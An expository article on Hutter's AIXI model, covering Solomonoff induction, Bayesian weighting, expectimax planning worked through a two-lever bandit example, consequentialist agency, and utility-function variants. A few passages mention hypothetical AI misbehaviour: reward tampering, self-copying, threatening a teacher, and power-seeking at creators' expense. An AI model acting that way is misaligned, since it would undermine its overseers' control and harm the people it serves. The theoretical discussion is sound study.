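# AIXI as a model of consequentialist agency, and how it differs from learning by reward association

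## The problem AIXI is meant to solve

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, a system that acts on its surroundings and receives information back from them. The agent starts without knowing what kind of world it is in. It gives some weight to every world that a computer program could simulate, revises those weights as evidence arrives, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but researchers use AIXI as an exact statement of what acting well in an unknown world might mean, which they can compare with actual learning systems.

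The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the model under the name AIξ in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He combined sequential decision theory, which covers agents that already know the relevant probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers the prediction of a sequence from an unknown source. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) developed the theory at length. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a more accessible textbook that adds the results of the intervening twenty years and calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Leike had already rejected that status for AIXI in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis largely about the model. The thesis treats AIXI as a description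 of a very capable agent that leaves out the engineering, not as a plan for building one.

Nobody can run AIXI, but its definition is still useful for reasoning about very intelligent machines. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists questions that people ask about such machines, including whether one would tamper with its own reward, copy itself, or threaten its teacher. AIXI is defined precisely enough that these questions could in principle be settled by proof, rather than left to opinion as they are for a vaguely specified machine. Hutter's own answers at that point were mostly "likely yes" or "likely no". A proof about AIXI applies to an actual system only to the extent that the system decides in the same way.

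### The loop of action and percept

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward rₜ. The *history* is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history, including those that never occur. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and action. The letter ν stands for any environment, and μ for the true one.

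The two-lever world is a very small example that will do for most purposes. The agent has two actions. The safe lever always pays 0.5, while the risky lever always pays 1 in world G and 0 in world H. The world never switches, and the agent observes only the payment. An agent in world H that pulls safe, safe and risky has the history "safe, 0.5; safe, 0.5; risky, 0". One possible policy is to pull the risky lever once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise pull the safe lever from then on. Researchers call such problems multi-armed bandits, after slot machines, and Leike introduces them as the simplest case of the framework.

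The framework also allows much harder worlds than most research on learning from reward does. That research assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs for its next decision, that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's setting makes none of these assumptions. A lost Atari game starts again from the beginning, as Leike points out, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing further. A policy takes the whole history as its input because the latest percept may leave out something the agent needs. A shopper, for example, has to remember what is missing at home, since the supermarket shelves do not show it.

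The agent tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of its future rewards. An endless sum may grow without limit, so the definition must either count only the rewards of the next m steps (a *horizon*) or give later rewards less weight (a *discount*). If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 44 steps account for 99 percent of the total weight, so a discount works much like a horizon with a gradual cut-off.

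The length of the horizon can determine whether an agent is competent or useless. Hutter gives the example of an agent that plays one chess game after another and receives a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. With a horizon of one step, the agent expects zero reward from nearly every move, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Even with extra rewards for capturing pieces, it would still play very bad chess. With a horizon much longer than a game, the same agent tries to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can.

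### Acting with and without knowledge of the environment

Suppose first that the agent knows μ. Finding the best policy is then a calculation that runs backwards from the horizon. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, the agent takes each action in turn, lists the percepts that could follow, and adds to each percept's reward the best expected return obtainable from there on. It then averages these totals by the probabilities in μ and picks the action with the highest average. Repeating this back to the present gives, for a history h,

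V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ μ(e | h, a) · [ r + V(h, a, e) ],

where r is the reward in percept e, and V is zero once the horizon has passed. Hutter calls the agent that follows this rule AIμ, and says openly that there is nothing new in it. In the two-lever world the answer needs no calculation: pull the risky lever every time in G and the safe lever every time in H.

With unlimited computing power, chess becomes an easy problem of this kind. Hutter (2003) observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that driving a car does not. Nobody can write down μ for a street, so the best policy can't be calculated even with unlimited computing power, and it is hard even to say what that policy would be. Hutter offered AIXI as a definition for these cases.

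The two-lever world shows what goes wrong. Here are the returns of three policies over ten steps.

| Policy | Return in world G | Return in world H |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the risky lever | 10 | 0 |
| Always pull the safe lever | 5 | 5 |
| Try the risky lever once, then keep whichever lever pays more | 10 | 4.5 |

No policy gets the highest return in both environments. An agent that does not know which environment it is in therefore cannot follow the instruction "get the highest return in the true environment". It needs beliefs, expressed as weights on G and H. If the two are equally likely, trying the risky lever once has an expected return of 7.25, against 5 for the safe lever. If G has only a 1 in 20 chance, that return falls to 4.775, and the safe lever is better.

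But two agents can agree on every probability and still act differently. An agent that assigned even odds but chose by the worst case would never pull the risky lever, because a certain 5 is better than a possible 4.5. So the definition must also specify a rule for choosing actions, and AIXI's rule is to maximise expected return.

An agent can also predict well without learning enough to act well. If it always pulls the safe lever, it predicts every percept correctly but never finds out which world it is in. As Leike explains, an agent can learn what follows from its own policy but gets no evidence about actions it never takes. To learn about the risky lever, the agent must pull it, which loses half a point in world H. This is called the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

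Hutter moves from the known case to the unknown one by noting that the probabilities in μ may describe either a world that is truly random or a deterministic world about which the agent has only partial information. The backward calculation is the same in both cases, so one can replace the true probabilities with the agent's own uncertainty and obtain a policy for an agent that does not know its world. AIXI is the result when that uncertainty is a weighted mixture of all computable environments.

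### Consequentialist agents

AIXI chooses among possible actions by predicting the outcome of each and comparing those outcomes. Any agent that chooses this way is a *consequentialist agent*. The term describes how the agent decides and implies nothing about which outcomes are good.

Ethical consequentialism is a different idea from consequentialist agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes its most prominent form as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences. Most defenders offer this as a standard for judging acts, not a procedure for choosing them. The encyclopedia compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but the golfer does not calculate forces before the shot.

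An agent can meet the ethical standard without deciding as a consequentialist agent does, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who tells the truth out of habit, with no thought for results, may do exactly what the standard requires. A machine that ranks its options by how many goats each would add to Texas, which is the encyclopedia's example of an absurd moral theory, is fully a consequentialist agent.

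A thermostat is a good first test of the definition. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes a thermostat's rule as a policy: heater on below 70°F, off otherwise. The rule keeps the room near 70, but it contains no forecast of the room's temperature, so the thermostat does not switch the heater on in order to warm the room. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The thermostat fails this test because, if the heater were replaced with a cooling unit, it would still switch the unit on in a cold room. Any foresight belonged to the designers, who would have built a different thermostat had they known about the swap, so the paper counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

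Their test concerns what a system would do, while the definition of a consequentialist agent concerns how it decides, so a system can meet one without meeting the other. The same textbook describes a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random and improves by trial, error and reward. If that training continued after the swap, the thermostat would reverse its policy after enough cold evenings, without having to predict a temperature. Adaptation is therefore evidence of consequentialist choice, but not proof. The evidence is stronger if the system adapts as soon as it has the relevant information, before any bad results.

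A chess program that searches ahead shows that sign. It generates its legal moves, follows the replies and counter-replies to some depth, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer changes the rules it searches with, its next move can change before it has played a game under the new rules. The program compares only board positions, so it is a consequentialist agent only about chess, whereas AIXI's definition does not limit the subject matter.

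Habits are the hardest of these cases, because a habit can look exactly like a well-chosen action. Psychologists tell them apart by changing the value of the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes, since a habit would continue regardless. The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, and put the animals back at the lever with no reward on offer. Without the reward, the animals could not discover at the lever that pressing now brought something unpleasant, so any drop in pressing had to come from combining what they already knew about the lever with what they had learned about the reward. Animals with moderate training did press less. A study of mice, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a gentler method, giving the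 mice 45 minutes of free access to the flavour of drink they had been working for. Mice with limited training pressed less afterwards than they did after filling up on a different flavour.

The test can mislead if the experimenter fails to make the outcome less attractive, because an animal that still wants the food has reason to keep pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers then mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

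A fixed habit does not meet the definition, even when it produces the best action. After pulling the risky lever a thousand times in world G, an agent might pull it again without forecasting the result. A consequentialist agent in its place would pull the same lever, so their behaviour in G could not distinguish them. Their behaviour would differ only if someone told both that the risky lever had stopped giving rewards, because the consequentialist agent would then switch levers before its next pull.

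### Two senses of "reinforcement learning"

AIXI and the thermostat that learns by trial and error both fall under reinforcement learning, a term with two easily confused meanings. It can mean the problem of obtaining as much reward as possible in an environment the agent does not know. Leike states the problem in roughly those terms and deliberately leaves it vague, because a policy that gains in one environment may lose in another, as the ten-step returns above show. The term can also mean a family of training methods. In many of them, each reward directly changes the strength or stored value of the actions that preceded it.

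AIXI addresses the problem without using most of these methods. Suppose the risky lever gives a reward of 1. A typical method would raise a number attached to that lever, making another pull more likely. AIXI instead treats the reward as evidence that rules out world H. This improves its forecast for the risky lever, and it chooses based on that forecast. AIXI does not store action strengths for a reward to adjust. Some training methods learn a model of the environment and plan with it, and these are more similar to AIXI than the rest.

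Hutter wrote in 2003 that existing algorithms worked only in restricted domains and handled exploration badly. He suggested that AIXI might overcome all their problems except the computational ones, which have proved serious in practice. In 2016, Leike reported that neural-network learners easily outperformed the approximations of AIXI that people had managed to run.

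## AIXI's beliefs as a weighted mixture of computable environments

AIXI adjusts the weights on its environments using Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to follow with a short list of environments, although AIXI's full list includes every environment that a program can simulate.

### Bayes' rule on a list of two

Suppose the agent considers only worlds G and H, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. To predict a percept, it averages the percept's probabilities in the two worlds, using these weights. A payment of 1 from the risky lever has probability 1 in world G and 0 in world H, so the agent assigns it a probability of 1/3.

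Once the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. If the risky lever gives a reward of 1, H's weight becomes 2/3 × 0 = 0 and G's becomes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Dividing by the sum raises G's weight to 1, so a single reward makes the agent certain that it is in G.

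This evidence is decisive only because the risky lever never gives a reward under H. Suppose instead that it gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. After the same reward, H's weight is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and G's is 1/3. Dividing by their sum, 1/2, raises G's weight only to 2/3. Each further reward multiplies the odds on G by four.

| Percepts so far | Weight of G if H's risky lever never pays | Weight of G if it pays a quarter of the time |
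|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Safe lever pays 0.5, any number of times | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Risky lever pays 1, once | 1 | 2/3 |
| Risky lever pays 1, twice | 1 | 8/9 |
| Risky lever pays 0, once | 0 | 0 |

The safe lever never changes the weights. Both worlds predict its payment with certainty, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 1.

An environment that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero, because updating multiplies the existing weight. Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that no evidence can then change the agent's mind, which is a problem if that environment is the true one. An agent meant for unknown worlds therefore needs to give nonzero starting weights to a very large number of environments.

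### From two environments to every program

Solomonoff proposed such a list in 1964 for his theory of sequence prediction. He used a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. If fair coin flips supply the bits of the machine's program, the chance that they spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), which halves with each extra bit. Solomonoff took the probability of a sequence to be the chance that the machine's output begins with it, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all the programs whose output begins that way.

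Predicting with these probabilities is called Solomonoff induction, and the starting weights are the universal prior. Hutter gives the binary digits of π as an example. After the first few digits, the method gives a high probability to the correct next one. Programs are ruled out as soon as they print a wrong digit, while a short program for π keeps its weight.

Advocates of the method connect it with two old maxims. It gives shorter programs more weight, in line with Occam's razor, which recommends simple explanations. It also keeps every program until its output conflicts with the observations, in line with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits them. The length of the shortest program for something is its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with roughly a thousandth of the weight.

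Hutter extended prediction to AIXI by letting the programs read actions as well as write percepts. In his model, the agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment program reads, and the program writes percepts on a second tape, which the agent reads. The program must write percept eₜ after reading only the actions a₁ to aₜ. Hutter calls machines that work this way *chronological*.

The order matters because the agent chooses its next action after seeing the current percept. Suppose a rule gives a reward of 1 now if the agent's next pull will be of the safe lever, and 0 otherwise. If an agent pulls the risky lever after receiving 1 and the safe lever after receiving 0, neither reward satisfies the rule. A program couldn't carry out the rule either, because it would need the agent's next action before it could write the percept, and the agent doesn't choose that action until it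 sees the percept. A percept can depend on any part of the past.

The mixture ξ is then the total weight of the programs that fit the history:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p that writes e₁…eₜ when it reads a₁…aₜ. The double bar marks the actions as inputs. AIXI's mixture gives probabilities for percepts only, unlike the agents that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, designed to predict their own actions too.

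In the two-lever world, let the code for H be the single bit 0 and the code for G the two bits 10. Their weights are then 1/2 and 1/4. Dividing each by their sum, 3/4, gives the 2/3 and 1/3 used above. The example leaves out the infinitely many other programs that share the remaining 1/4 in AIXI.

A program with a fixed input always does the same thing, so chance comes from the coin flips that generate the input. In the version of H where the risky lever gives a reward a quarter of the time, the machine can read two more bits at each pull of that lever and output a reward of 1 only if both are 0. Under H, a reward on the first pull then requires the input 000, which has a weight of 1/8, compared with 1/4 for G's code. The probability of G after that reward is again 2/3.

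One can therefore group the programs by the environments they simulate, whether random or not, and write the mixture as a weighted average:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵥ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), where the sum runs over all environments ν and w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

For sequence prediction, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states that the two sums agree up to a constant factor, and Leike treats them as equivalent definitions for AIXI as well. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives each environment the posterior weight

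w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

and the probability of the next percept is the average of the environments' predictions under these new weights.

The mixture ξ is itself an environment, since it gives a probability for each percept after any history and action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states that, under any policy, ξ gives each history the same probability as drawing one environment at random by weight and running the policy there. AIXI can therefore plan in ξ just as an informed agent plans in μ.

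### Programs that stop writing

Some programs write a few percepts and then compute forever without writing another. Suppose the code 11 belongs to a program that writes one payment of 0.5 and then gets stuck. Its weight is 1/4, so the weights of H, G and the stuck program add up to 1. After one pull of the safe lever, all three fit the history. For a second pull, H and G, which have a combined weight of 3/4, both predict 0.5, but the stuck program predicts nothing, so the probabilities for the next percept add up to only 3/4.

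A function whose probabilities may sum to less than 1 in this way is a *semimeasure*. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which they sum to exactly 1. If the second payment does arrive, the stuck program no longer fits, and G and H are back at 1/3 and 2/3.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that programs that fail to give complete predictions cannot be excluded at the start, because no algorithm can determine which programs they are. A program that has produced no output for a billion steps may be stuck or may be about to produce more.

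For the same reason, one can only approximate the value of ξ from below. To do this, one runs all the programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to a running total whenever it outputs the given percepts. The total rises towards the true value and never exceeds it, but there is no general way to know how far it still has to rise, because a slow program may yet finish. Functions that can be approximated this way are called *lower semicomputable*. AIXI's list contains all the environments with lower semicomputable probabilities, including the defective ones, and the mixture is also lower semicomputable but not computable.

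Solomonoff normalisation corrects for the missing probability by dividing each prediction by the total, which turns the 3/4 in the example back into 1. This amounts to ignoring the programs that write nothing at that step. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that there is any canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable. They describe two ways to interpret it if it is left in place. It can represent the chance that the interaction ends, which some researchers call death, or complete ignorance of what comes next. Under the second interpretation, the missing quarter could belong to any percept, so the agent has a range of acceptable probabilities instead of a single number.

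### Why the predictions converge

Most of what researchers can prove about AIXI's beliefs comes from one inequality. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

This property, called *dominance*, holds for every environment on the list and every history, and the constant w(ν) does not shrink as the history grows.

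Suppose first that the true environment μ is deterministic. It gives the actual percepts a probability of 1, so by dominance ξ always gives them at least w(μ). If the agent guesses the most probable percept at each step, then whenever it is wrong, the percept that arrived had a probability of at most 1/2, and the mixture's probability for the whole history falls by at least half. Since that probability can't drop below w(μ), the agent makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) wrong guesses. If μ has a weight of 2^(−100), the agent will never make more than 100 wrong guesses, even though there are about 10³⁰ different 100-bit codes. In the two-lever world, G starts with a weight of 1/3, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, which allows one mistake. The agent makes it on its first pull of the risky lever, when it expects 0 and receives 1.

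If μ does involve chance, even an agent that knows μ keeps guessing wrong, so one has to compare probabilities instead of counting mistakes. Dominance says that the ratio μ/ξ for the whole history is never more than 1/w(μ). The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term for each step. The expected value of each term, given the history up to that step, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one prediction is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictions agree. So

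Σₜ (expected divergence between μ and ξ at step t) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

An endless sum of non-negative terms can stay below a fixed number only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's predictions approach the true ones. With a weight of 2^(−100), the limit on the sum is about 69. A standard inequality then limits the expected sum of squared errors in the probabilities to about 35. The expected number of steps on which the agent's probabilities are wrong by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,500, however long the agent runs.

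Leike derives a stronger result from dominance, covering the whole future and not only the next percept. For any policy the agent follows, its estimate of that policy's return converges to the true value with probability 1. The result does not require the environment to settle into a steady pattern or to allow recovery from mistakes. Meulemans and colleagues stress that this kind of convergence holds even where the future differs from the past, provided the true process is among the hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*.

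AIXI assumes that the true environment is one of the computable environments in its mixture. Leike considers this a weak assumption because a program can in principle compute the predictions of today's fundamental physics, and nobody has found evidence that the universe is uncomputable. Prediction can still work when the assumption fails. For example, a coin may have a bias that no program can compute, but there are computable biases arbitrarily close to it. The mixture never identifies the exact bias, but its average error in predicting the next toss still goes to zero.

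For any predictor, one can construct a sequence of two symbols in which the next symbol is always the one the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor will be wrong at least half the time on this sequence. No program can generate the sequence constructed this way for Solomonoff's mixture, because dominance implies that the mixture's mistakes on a computable sequence must eventually stop.

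The limit on mistakes also doesn't determine when they happen. A program could behave like G until the billionth pull of the risky lever and then give no reward. "One billion" is a short description, so this program is only a little longer than G's, and no earlier percept counts against it. The agent must therefore keep some doubt about that pull, even after hundreds of millions of rewards. Leike notes that this is why the mixture's confidence in a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, even though the total number of mistakes is small.

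### Actions the agent never takes

Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof of convergence. Both μ and ξ take the same actions as inputs, and the proof works for any sequence of actions. It therefore applies to the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes, but does not apply to what would have followed other actions.

If an agent in world G only ever pulls the safe lever, the convergence theorem holds with no prediction error. But after a million pulls, the agent's weight on G is still 1/3, and it still assigns a 1/3 chance to the risky lever giving a reward of 1, when the true chance is 1. Dominance implies that the agent can be wrong about the risky lever only once, but the agent has to pull that lever to make the mistake and learn from it.

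An agent can sometimes infer what an untried action would do. If the safe lever gave a reward of 0.5 in G and 0.4 in H, one safe pull would reveal the risky lever's reward. AIXI's list contains many short programs that link one action's results to another's. But it also contains programs without such links, and the theorem doesn't establish which programs will remain consistent with the history.

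AIXI's predictions about actions it never takes may always depend on its starting weights, which depend on the choice of universal machine. One machine can imitate another using a translation program. If the program needed in either direction is at most c bits long, switching machines changes a weight by a factor of at most about 2^c and the limit on mistakes by at most about c. The constant c can be large, and some machines make AIXI behave very badly, though Solomonoff's advocates regard the ambiguity as minor.

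Another objection, a philosophical one, is that any justification for an inference is relative to a prior, and no prior is universal. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) contrasts this usual Bayesian view with advocates' claim that the method solves the problem of induction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Solomonoff induction as making the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments, but this doesn't settle the matter because the average uses the same prior that needs justifying.

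*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers a partial defence. It proves that another predictor can do better than an oracle-equipped version of the method only to the extent that it already contained information about the data. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that a rival predictor does better without prior knowledge, but it does not single out one machine.

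In the two-lever world, a different machine might give G the one-bit code and H the two-bit code, which would reverse their weights. If the agent is in G and pulls the risky lever, the first reward removes the difference in beliefs between the two machines. An agent that only ever pulls the safe lever will keep assigning the risky lever a 1/3 chance of giving a reward under the original machine and a 2/3 chance under the new one.

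## AIXI's choices as expected reward over future steps

An agent that gives world G a weight of 1/3 could reasonably pull either lever, because beliefs alone do not determine a choice. AIXI's choice also depends on how many pulls it has left. It takes the safe lever with one pull left and the risky one with three.

### The equation from the inside out

Hutter fits the whole model into one line, while warning readers not to expect to grasp its full meaning from it. If m is the last step that counts, then at step t AIXI takes the action

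aₜ = arg maxₐ Σₑ maxₐ Σₑ … maxₐ Σₑ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Each step from t to m has one pair "maxₐ Σₑ", a maximum over that step's possible actions and a sum over its possible percepts. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, rather than the maximum itself.

The innermost sum, over programs p, is the mixture ξ applied to a history made up of the actual past and an imagined future. Programs that contradict the actual past drop out of the sum, so the equation needs no separate learning rule. The equation also omits the division that turns weights into probabilities. In the two-lever world, G and H start with raw weights of 1/4 and 1/2. With one pull left, the safe lever scores 0.5 × 3/4 = 3/8 and the risky lever scores 1 × 1/4 = 1/4. Dividing both scores by 3/4 gives the expected rewards, 1/2 and 1/3, without changing which lever scores higher.

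The bracket adds up the rewards in the imagined part of the history. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them.

Each complete future now has a return and a weight, and the calculation works backwards from the last step, as it does for an agent that knows its environment. Each Σₑ takes an average and each maxₐ picks the best action. Hutter compares this alternation to minimax, in which a game-playing program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's best reply. AIXI's environment need not be an opponent, so its method, called expectimax, replaces the opponent's choice with an average.

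One can also write the calculation one step at a time. Let Q(h, a) be the expected return from taking action a after history h and then acting as well as possible. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines AIXI in this form, as the agent that picks the action with the highest Q in the mixture. With a fixed last step, the equations are

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + V(h, a, e) ],

V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a),

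with V equal to zero after step m. Apart from the new symbol Q, the only change from the informed agent's rule is that ξ has replaced μ. But this has an important consequence. The term V(h, a, e) uses the predictions that ξ would make after percept e, so the agent's plan already takes into account what it would learn along the way.

### Three pulls in the two-lever world

Suppose G has a weight of 1/3, H has a weight of 2/3, and the agent considers no other worlds. One pull of the risky lever reveals which world the agent is in, so its weight on G is always 1/3, 1 or 0. The table covers every situation that can arise in three pulls.

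| Pulls left | Weight on G | Q of the safe lever | Q of the risky lever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | Risky |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | Safe |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Safe |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Risky |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | Safe |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/3 × (1 + 1) + 2/3 × (0 + 1/2) = 1 | Either |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 | 1/3 × (1 + 2) + 2/3 × (0 + 1) = 5/3 | Risky |

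With one pull left, the agent has no later pull in which to use what it learns, so it chooses the safe lever. With two left, the other lever has a lower expected reward on the first pull, but the information it gives raises the expected reward of the second pull by the same amount. The equation then allows either lever, so a full definition of the agent also needs a rule for breaking ties.

With three pulls left, the agent can start with either lever. If it starts with the risky lever, it receives 1 with probability 1/3, knows it is in G, and pulls the same lever twice more for a total of 3. Otherwise it receives 0, knows it is in H, and pulls the safe lever twice for a total of 1. The expected total is 5/3. If it starts with the safe lever, it receives 0.5 and learns nothing. The remaining two pulls have an expected reward of 1 whichever lever it chooses next, so the expected total is 3/2.

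Pulling the risky lever first gives the higher total expected reward. It lowers the expected reward from the first pull by 1/6, but raises the expected reward from the other two pulls from 1 to 4/3, because the agent can choose those pulls after seeing the first result.

This is why the averages and maxima in the equation have to alternate. An agent that had to commit to all three pulls in advance could expect at most 3/2, by always choosing the safe lever. Its best sequence that includes the risky lever is worth only 4/3. An agent that knew its world before the first pull would expect 2, from a return of 3 in G and 1.5 in H. AIXI's 5/3 lies between 3/2 and 2 because each of its actions can depend on earlier percepts but not on later ones.

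### Exploration as part of the plan

AIXI pulls the risky lever because that pull begins the plan with the highest expected return. The equation has no separate term for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* contrasts this with the exploration bonuses used in some learning systems, which reward an agent for anything new or unpredictable. If a third lever never gave any reward but displayed a new random number at each pull, a bonus for unpredictability could keep an agent pulling it forever. AIXI would ignore that lever unless the numbers might help it earn reward elsewhere.

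In the two-lever world, suppose G has weight w and the agent has m pulls left. Trying the risky lever first has a higher expected return than always pulling the safe lever if w is greater than 1/(m + 1). This threshold is 1/4 with three pulls left and 1/11 with ten. If w is below the threshold, the agent pulls the safe lever, which doesn't change its beliefs and leaves fewer pulls in which to use any discovery. It therefore never tries the risky lever, even if it is in G.

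An agent above the threshold should explore immediately. In H, the agent loses half a point by testing, no matter when it tests. In G, it loses another half point for each pull it waits. If G has a weight of 1/3, each pull spent waiting reduces expected reward by 1/6, which is the difference between 5/3 and 3/2.

The agent also stops exploring when doing so no longer increases its expected reward. After a single reward of 0, it is certain that it is in H and never tries the risky lever again. The full AIXI would still give some weight to programs in which the lever starts giving rewards later, but it would try the lever again only if the expected gain exceeded the reward it would give up.

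How well AIXI's planned exploration works depends on its beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that acting on a universal prior does not produce enough exploration to remove the prior's bias, which matters for whether AIXI is optimal.

AIXI can choose an action that has never brought it any reward. At its first pull, it has tried neither lever, and it picks the one with the lower expected immediate reward. Chess with a reward only for winning is a less artificial example. AIXI can prefer a move it has never played if the programs that fit its past games predict that the move leads to a win.

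The example also shows that the same beliefs can lead to different actions. An agent with a weight of 1/3 on G pulls the safe lever if it has one pull left and the risky lever if it has three. A reward of 0 from the risky lever is as informative as a reward of 1, since either one reveals which world the agent is in. The agent considers which reward is better only when it compares plans, not when it updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Hutter describes learning and planning as the agent's two key elements.

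### How AIXI meets the definition of a consequentialist agent

A consequentialist agent chooses actions by comparing the outcomes it predicts for them. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes this as having preferences over ends and choosing means by their predicted ends. AIXI fits this definition closely, and each clause corresponds to a part of its equation.

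AIXI predicts outcomes by summing over programs. For each possible sequence of actions, including actions the agent will never take, the sum gives a weight to every sequence of percepts that could follow.

*It has a preference over them.* The bracket gives each imagined future a number, its total reward, and a higher number is better.

*It compares them.* The averages and maxima reduce all the futures that could follow an action to a single value, Q.

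AIXI uses an arg max to select the action with the highest Q. Apart from tie-breaking, nothing else affects the choice. The equation has no term for how often the agent has taken an action before or how much reward followed it.

We can check the last clause by changing the other parts. If the agent has three pulls left and the weight on G falls from 1/3 to 1/5, the risky lever's Q falls to 7/5 and the agent immediately switches to the safe lever, without any bad experience of the risky one.

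Arbital adds that whenever people infer an agent's actions from its preferences, they assume something about what the agent can foresee. For example, people who predict that a machine built to make paperclips would improve its own abilities assume that the machine can foresee the effects of doing so. For AIXI, the assumption holds for anything a program can simulate, at least to the extent that AIXI's weights are accurate.

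AIXI chooses actions to maximize expected future reward and uses past rewards only as evidence for its predictions. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 on its first pull, and every program that still fits the history predicts that it will never give another. AIXI then switches to any other lever with a higher expected reward.

AIXI compares histories of percepts rather than states of the world. It values two futures equally if they contain the same rewards, whatever else happens in them. This matters if the agent can interfere with the source of its reward.

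### Utility functions in place of reward

The sum of rewards is only one way to score a history. Wyeth and Hutter replace it with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each whole history, and define the agent as the policy with the highest expected utility under the same mixture. The environments then need not produce rewards and can send only observations. Their safety argument for this change is that an agent that maximises reward would be driven to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. A utility function that users can specify would at least let them change the goal itself.

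Suppose that three pulls are left, G has a weight of 1/3, and u is 1 if the three payments add up to at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Three safe pulls are certain to reach that total. Starting with the risky lever reaches it only in G, so starting that way has an expected utility of 1/3. This agent pulls the safe lever, although it has the same beliefs and considers the same futures as the agent that chose the risky one. If u is instead 1 for any history that includes a risky pull, the agent pulls the risky lever even with a single pull left. This second utility is a crude version of a goal that Laurent Orseau proposed for knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise for its own sake. Wyeth and Hutter's framework includes Orseau's agents as special cases.

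Both agents are as consequentialist as the original, because they predict, compare and select in the same way and differ from it only in what they prefer. Someone still has to choose the utility function, which must depend only on the actions and percepts in the history.

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a button gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it. The reward for first pressing it at step t is 1 − 1/t, with no discount for delay. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 11 gives slightly more. Every policy that eventually presses the button is therefore worse than one that waits a step longer, and a policy that never presses it gets no reward.

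To rule out such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be *continuous*, which roughly means that the first n steps of a history determine its utility to within a margin that shrinks to zero as n grows. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after step 100 can change the return by less than 0.0003. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because a history with no press in its first n steps may end up with a utility of 0 or of nearly 1, however large n is. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy.

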